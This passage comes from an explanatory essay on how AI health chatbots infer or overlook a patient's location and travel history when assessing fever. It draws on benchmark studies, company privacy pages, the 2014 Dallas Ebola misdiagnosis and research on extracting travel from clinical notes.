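Some HealthBench criteria also assume that the user is in the United States. *Beyond the Rubric* (2025) used HealthBench to assess Myna Bolo, an Indian chatbot for sexual and reproductive health. Answers that gave Indian laws or prices sometimes scored low because of this assumption, so a model could score higher by treating Indian users as Americans.

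Japanese researchers found similar problems. *Filling in the Clinical Gaps in Benchmark* (2025) found that nearly 17% of the conversations contain something that does not fit Japan. About a third of the roughly 1,000 criteria needed country-specific changes for *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version that clinicians reviewed. A high score on the original may therefore partly reflect familiarity with American care.

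These HealthBench scores and the results from MedClarify and the Oxford trial don't show how often models ask about travel. Researchers could measure this by giving models fever cases that leave out the patient's trip, alongside cases such as a broken wrist, where asking about malarial areas would waste the patient's time. Real people should play at least some of the patients, because a simulated patient will mention the trip when asked, while a person may forget a weekend in Limpopo and answer "no".

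## Systems that fill in the patient's location themselves

If a patient doesn't mention a place, the software may add one. Phones, browsers and user accounts indicate roughly where a person is, and an assistant can pass this to the model along with the symptoms. Asiedu and colleagues warned about LLMs that diagnose from a location detected this way.

### From a phone's location to a late malaria test

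Suppose the woman who caught malaria in Cameroon had asked a chatbot about her fever from her home in the UK. An automatically added location would harm her only if several things happened in turn:

| Step | Evidence | What is still conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| The software learns her town from her internet connection, phone, account or earlier chats | Companies describe this in their help pages | Very little |
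| The town reaches the model when she asks about her fever | Companies describe this for local searches | Whether it happens with health questions |
| The model assumes she fell ill from something she caught there, and malaria drops down the list | Gemini Ultra's accuracy fell when researchers moved patients to San Francisco | Whether the fall was an error, and whether a location from a device has the same effect |
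| The model does not ask about travel | Some people in the Oxford trial never supplied the missing facts | How often current models ask |
| She stays at home and gets a malaria test late | Doctors have made this mistake with real patients | Whether an AI system has caused it |

Doctors missed malaria in this woman and in the man in Leuven who later needed intensive care. Those cases show how dangerous the last step is, but they don't prove that an AI system has harmed anyone this way.

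A system's failure to ask about the patient's location may matter more than the town it adds. A model that receives a question in British English may already assume that the patient is somewhere without malaria, so adding the name of a British town would change little. Wong's headache experiment fits this idea, since naming Mumbai changed Gemini's advice in English more than naming the United States did.

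A detected location may therefore have the most influence when it is unexpected. For example, a tourist who develops a fever the morning after landing in Lagos has fallen ill too soon to have caught malaria there, but the phone's location could still steer a model towards that diagnosis.

### Where assistants get a location

Most assistants can estimate a user's location from their IP address, a number that identifies an internet connection. The details below come from OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Anthropic's *Does Claude use my location?* and a help page from DuckDuckGo, whose Duck.ai service passes questions to other companies' models.

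| Assistant | Approximate location | Precise location |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | From the IP address; saved memories can also supply a place | Only if the user turns it on |
| Gemini | From the IP address, or the home or work address in the user's Google account | With permission, though another service such as Google Maps may also supply it |
| Claude | City or region from the IP address, for features such as web search; users can turn this off | In the mobile app, depends on the device's settings |
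| Duck.ai | Time zone and preferred units; the city only if the user turns it on | Not shared |

An assistant may obtain the user's residence, such as a home address in a Google account, or their current location. An IP address usually gives a rough current location, but a VPN, which routes a connection through another computer, can make the user appear to be in a city they have never visited. ChatGPT may remember that someone lives in San Francisco. If that person asks about a fever while on holiday in Thailand, the memory and the IP address point to different countries, and OpenAI does not explain which one ChatGPT would use. The person may also have caught the illness somewhere else.

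The companies give restaurants, coffee shops, news and weather as examples of how they use location. OpenAI and Anthropic do not say on these pages whether location also affects answers about symptoms, and neither does Google in its explanation of location data. The systems may not add a location to a question about a fever.

Web search is one way that a location filled in by the system could affect a diagnosis. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for good restaurants "near me" and ChatGPT searches for "top restaurants San Francisco". If ChatGPT added a town to a search about fever in the same way, the results might be mostly about the local flu season. Manczak and colleagues found that models often gave up a correct diagnosis after reading a misleading passage presented as a search result.

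Users may not notice that a system has assumed their location. Google says its ordinary search engine can disclose, in a line under the results, that it used a saved home or work address. OpenAI describes settings for controlling location and suggests naming a city if local results show the wrong area, but it does not describe a similar label on ChatGPT's answers. Someone with a fever is much less likely to notice that malaria is missing from a list of possible diagnoses than someone looking for dinner is to notice that a restaurant is in the wrong city.

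In *How did ChatGPT determine my location?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user was puzzled that ChatGPT knew where they were. ChatGPT could not explain it and called it a paradox. Another user suggested that the location came from the IP address. One thread is weak evidence of what most users understand, but it shows that asking the model is not a reliable way to learn how it got a user's location.

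### Products built for health questions

In January 2026, OpenAI reported that over 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health and wellness. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) put the figure at more than 300 million by July and announced that US users could connect their medical records and Apple Health data.

During setup, the software asks users to review their conditions, medicines and family history. OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT*, the help page for the feature, does not mention a similar step for travel or any use of location. Like its competitors, OpenAI tells users not to rely on the product for diagnosis, but people with a fever will probably still ask it what they have.

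An earlier version kept health chats apart from other conversations but could still use some facts from outside them, such as a recent relocation, according to Tech Edition's *ChatGPT introduces dedicated Health experience for personal wellness support*. If someone had planned a trip to Cameroon with ChatGPT in August, that fact would be far more useful in a September health chat than the name of their town. Apps that users connected to the earlier version could also receive an approximate location, according to OpenAI, so the assistant may not be the only software that makes assumptions about where a user is.

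Microsoft's Copilot Health lets users in the United States ask what their symptoms might mean. Its profile can store age, sex, medical history and health goals. Microsoft's *About Copilot Health* mentions location only as a way to find a doctor, and the company's *Introducing Copilot Health* adds that users can search for clinicians by language and insurance.

A separate Microsoft page gives a detailed trip itinerary as an example of a conversation that ordinary Copilot saves. Copilot Health stores its data separately and, when people start using it, offers to review only their earlier conversations about health. An itinerary might not count as one, so Copilot could have the exact dates and towns of a trip while Copilot Health had no record that the user had been away.

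### The trip that a Dallas doctor did not see

A hospital in Dallas had a similar problem in 2014. On 25 September, Thomas Eric Duncan, 45, came to the emergency department of Texas Health Presbyterian Hospital with a fever, abdominal pain and a headache. He had arrived from Liberia five days earlier, during the largest known Ebola epidemic. His temperature rose to 102.9°F (39.4°C) during the visit, but the hospital treated him for possible sinusitis and sent him home. He returned by ambulance on 28 September. Two days later, tests confirmed Ebola, and he died on 8 October. *Ebola Virus Disease Cluster in the United States* (Chevalier, Chung and colleagues, 2014) gives the official account.

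The hospital had prepared for such a patient. Daniel Varga, chief clinical officer of its parent company, told the U.S. Congress on 16 October that the hospital had received a CDC advisory on 28 July asking doctors to consider Ebola in feverish patients from the affected countries. On 1 August, an email reminded hospital leaders that the emergency department's electronic record included a travel question for every patient.

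A nurse asked about travel and recorded the answer. Four physicians and a nurse later carried out the first outside review of what went wrong (Medical Xpress, 2015), and *Expert panel on what went wrong at THR* (Monegain) lists their findings. The travel history was in the flu-screening part of the record, which did not appear on the doctor's standard assessment screen. The nurse did not mention it to him because it was already in the record. The doctor did not ask about travel because he did not think it mattered for these symptoms. He did ask where Duncan was from, but got a different answer from the one the nurse had recorded.

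Both answers could have been true, because "Where are you from?" does not ask where someone was last week.

In CBS News' *Dallas doctor explains why he sent Ebola patient home*, the doctor, Joseph Howard Meier, says he did not know Duncan had come from Liberia. If he had, he says, he would have called the CDC and begun an evaluation for Ebola. Doctors may be too confident afterwards about what they would have done, but his claim is plausible given the CDC's advisory. Duncan's sister and fiancée said he had told staff he was from Liberia, but the hospital's records mention only Africa. That answer might have been less persuasive, because the epidemic was concentrated in three of the continent's countries.

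The missed diagnosis at Duncan's first visit delayed his isolation by more than two days. Health officials initially traced 48 people who had been exposed without adequate protection, including ten who had travelled in his ambulance before crews fully cleaned it. None of the 48 developed Ebola. Two nurses did, but they had cared for him in protective equipment, so the missed diagnosis probably did not directly cause their infections.

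The hospital gave conflicting accounts of how much its software was to blame. It then began asking patients about travel at their first contact with emergency staff and showing the answer to everyone involved in their care, according to Health Data Management's *Ebola Misdiagnosis by Texas Hospital Leads to EHR Changes*. AI assistants need the same fix, because a trip mentioned in a medical record or an old chat is useful only if the software includes it in the prompt when the patient asks about a fever.

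### Malaria in people who had not travelled

Asking only about foreign travel can also mislead. In 2023, ten people in the United States caught malaria from local mosquitoes, seven in Sarasota County, Florida, and one each in Texas, Arkansas and Maryland. These were the country's first such cases in 20 years. The CDC asked doctors to consider malaria in people with an unexplained fever even if they had not been abroad, especially in the affected areas.

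Ten cases are very few compared with the roughly 2,000 that travellers bring into the United States each year. A model that rated malaria unlikely in Americans who had stayed at home would still have been right almost every time. But a lack of foreign travel should not have led it to rule out malaria, especially in Sarasota that summer.

In this situation, a phone's location would have been useful because the patients had caught malaria near home. The model would also have needed recent news of the outbreak, since its training data might have ended months earlier. But the phone's location could have misled the model if someone had spent a week in Sarasota and fallen ill after returning to Chicago, and that person could also have truthfully denied any travel abroad.

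### What location is good for

A patient's location has several legitimate uses in medical advice, but they don't all depend on the same place:

| Use | Place that matters |
|---|---|
| Emergency number, nearest hospital, available tests | Current location |
| Recognising a local outbreak | Place of exposure, which is often close to home |
| Choosing a drug for malaria | Place of exposure, because resistance differs by region |
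| Finding a regular doctor who takes the patient's insurance | Residence |

An approximate location from the IP address would probably have spared the participant in the Oxford trial the Australian emergency number.

Drug resistance is a less obvious case. A doctor in London who treats falciparum malaria needs to know where the patient caught it, because chloroquine, an older drug, no longer works against the parasite in most of the world. For an ordinary bladder infection, resistance near the patient's home is usually more relevant. But if the patient has recently been in a hospital abroad, resistance at that hospital may matter more.

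Turning off location for every health question would therefore be a poor solution, because patients would lose these benefits and the model would still lack information about where they had been.

### Asking about travel and recording the answer

The simplest safeguard is for the assistant to ask a feverish patient, "Have you been away from home in the past year, including within your own country?" If the answer is yes, it can ask where and when the patient went and what they did there. The one-year period comes from the CDC's advice on malaria. Asking about trips within the country would help to catch a South African's weekend in Limpopo or an American's holiday in Sarasota.

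Most people would answer no. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of the 300 million people who ask ChatGPT about health each week have a fever, and that 0.5% of those have just returned from a malarial region, as in the San Francisco example. ChatGPT would then question three million people to find 15,000 travellers, so the question should be short.

Asking about exposure can also prevent unnecessary alarm. *Clinical Inquiries Regarding Ebola Virus Disease Received by CDC* describes inquiries from US clinicians and health departments about 650 people between July and November 2014. Of these people, 490 (75%) had neither been to an affected country nor had contact with an Ebola patient or their body fluids. Only 118 had both a risk factor and a symptom consistent with Ebola. After the Ebola diagnosis in Dallas, inquiries rose to a peak of 227 a week, and most of the increase concerned people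 with no risk factor.

Asking can also make the diagnosis worse, because models can give the answer too much weight, as they did in the Mount Sinai experiment. For malaria, this may lead only to an extra blood test, but a false suspicion of Ebola could put a patient in isolation and delay treatment for something else.

After asking, the software should keep residence, current location and place of exposure in separate fields, much as GIDEON has a field for the country of infection. *Ongoing guidance for infectious disease care for migrants and immigrants*, a 2026 clinical review, describes a 32-year-old Ugandan home health aide with a high fever, severe diarrhoea and bleeding gums. She returned from Uganda seven days ago, after working at a rural health site, and fell ill yesterday. The dates fit Ebola, and the review advises isolating her immediately.

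A single field containing her phone's location would miss the country, the work and the dates, so the place-of-exposure field should record all three. It also needs separate values for "unknown" and "no travel", as the San Francisco example showed. The system should record the date of the answer too, because "no recent travel" may be true in June but dangerously out of date by August.

Developers could also label a device's location as approximate and tell the model that it does not show where the patient caught the disease. The base-rate instruction in the Mount Sinai experiment reduced the models' errors considerably, so this one might help too. Researchers would need to test it both on patients whose location is misleading and on patients who fell ill close to home.

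An assistant that does not ask could at least state its assumption, for example "This answer assumes you have been in Manchester for the past month." A patient who has just returned from Cameroon could then correct it. But this works only if the patient reads the sentence and realises that it matters, so a direct question is probably better.

### Finding trips in medical notes

Some patients' trips are already in their medical notes. *Automated Travel History Extraction From Clinical Notes* (Peterson, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that looks for these trips in the records of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The researchers used notes on 2,274 patients who had been tested for Zika, dengue or chikungunya. Annotators read 4,584 short passages and marked the places that patients had visited. The researchers then trained the program on 80% of these passages.

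On passages the system had not seen before, 88.0% of the places it extracted were correct, and it found 83.3% of the places it should have. Its F1 score, which combines the two measures, was 85.6%. For two general-purpose programs for recognising place names, only 40% and 36% of the extracted places were correct. Many place names in medical notes do not refer to places the patient has been. "Berlin" may refer to a sleep questionnaire, and "Jamaica" may be a neighbourhood in New York. Standard forms also name countries, such as Liberia, that the patient has not visited.

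An earlier version scored 79.5% on the test passages but 74.9% on the notes of 57 new patients, which was not good enough for the infectious disease analysts. Its errors included treating planned trips as past ones and missing places with unusual spellings. Peterson and colleagues then raised the score on the test passages to 85.6%, but they do not report another test on new patients. If the same gap remained, the improved version would score about 81% on new patients' notes.

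People find the task difficult too. When a note mentioned travelling to visit a sister in Hungary in May, one annotator marked it as a past trip and another as a future one.

The program has gaps that would matter for diagnosis. It does not extract dates, so it can't tell whether a trip falls within a disease's incubation period. The researchers designed it to find travel outside the continental United States, so it might miss a holiday in Florida. They also did not train it to recognise statements that a patient had not travelled, so if it finds no trip, the patient may have stayed at home or nobody may have asked.

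During the spread of Zika, if a patient in a midwestern state had the virus but the program found no travel history, the department's analysts could read the full record to check whether the patient had caught it locally. An AI assistant could similarly treat a missing travel history as a reason to ask about travel.

By July 2020, the program had processed more than 18 million documents. It helped analysts choose which possible COVID-19 cases to review in January and February 2020, but became less useful once the virus was spreading within the United States. On 12 February, the CDC's testing criteria mentioned travel to Wuhan or Hubei, but by 4 March they no longer did. A safeguard based on travel therefore needs updating once a disease is spreading locally.

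Peterson and colleagues did not test larger language models because the department's computers lacked the graphics processors needed to run them. Today's LLMs can probably distinguish past trips from planned ones more reliably and also extract the dates. Developers should still test them on new patients' notes, because an invented trip could be as misleading as a missed one. No program can find a trip that nobody wrote down, such as the woman's trip to Cameroon.

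### Privacy

A travel history can reveal a person's family ties, religion or immigration status, as well as their exposure to disease. Information that people give a chatbot often has less legal protection than their medical records. A specialist explains in Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026) that HIPAA, the main US law on medical privacy, applies to organisations such as health care providers and insurers, and that the United States has no general privacy law to cover other organisations. OpenAI and Microsoft promise not to use connected medical records to train their models, but this is company policy and could change.

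Location data can also remain stored after the conversation ends. Google reduces a stored location to an area of more than three square kilometres with at least 1,000 users. If a human reviewer examines a chat, Google may keep the chat and related data, including location information, for up to three years, even if the user deletes the chat.

A phone's full location history could show a trip its owner had forgotten. It could also reveal every clinic, place of worship and private home the person had visited, which is far more than a doctor needs to know about a fever. Asking the patient is less intrusive but depends on memory. An assistant could suggest that patients check the dates in their phone's calendar or photos and type in only the relevant trip.
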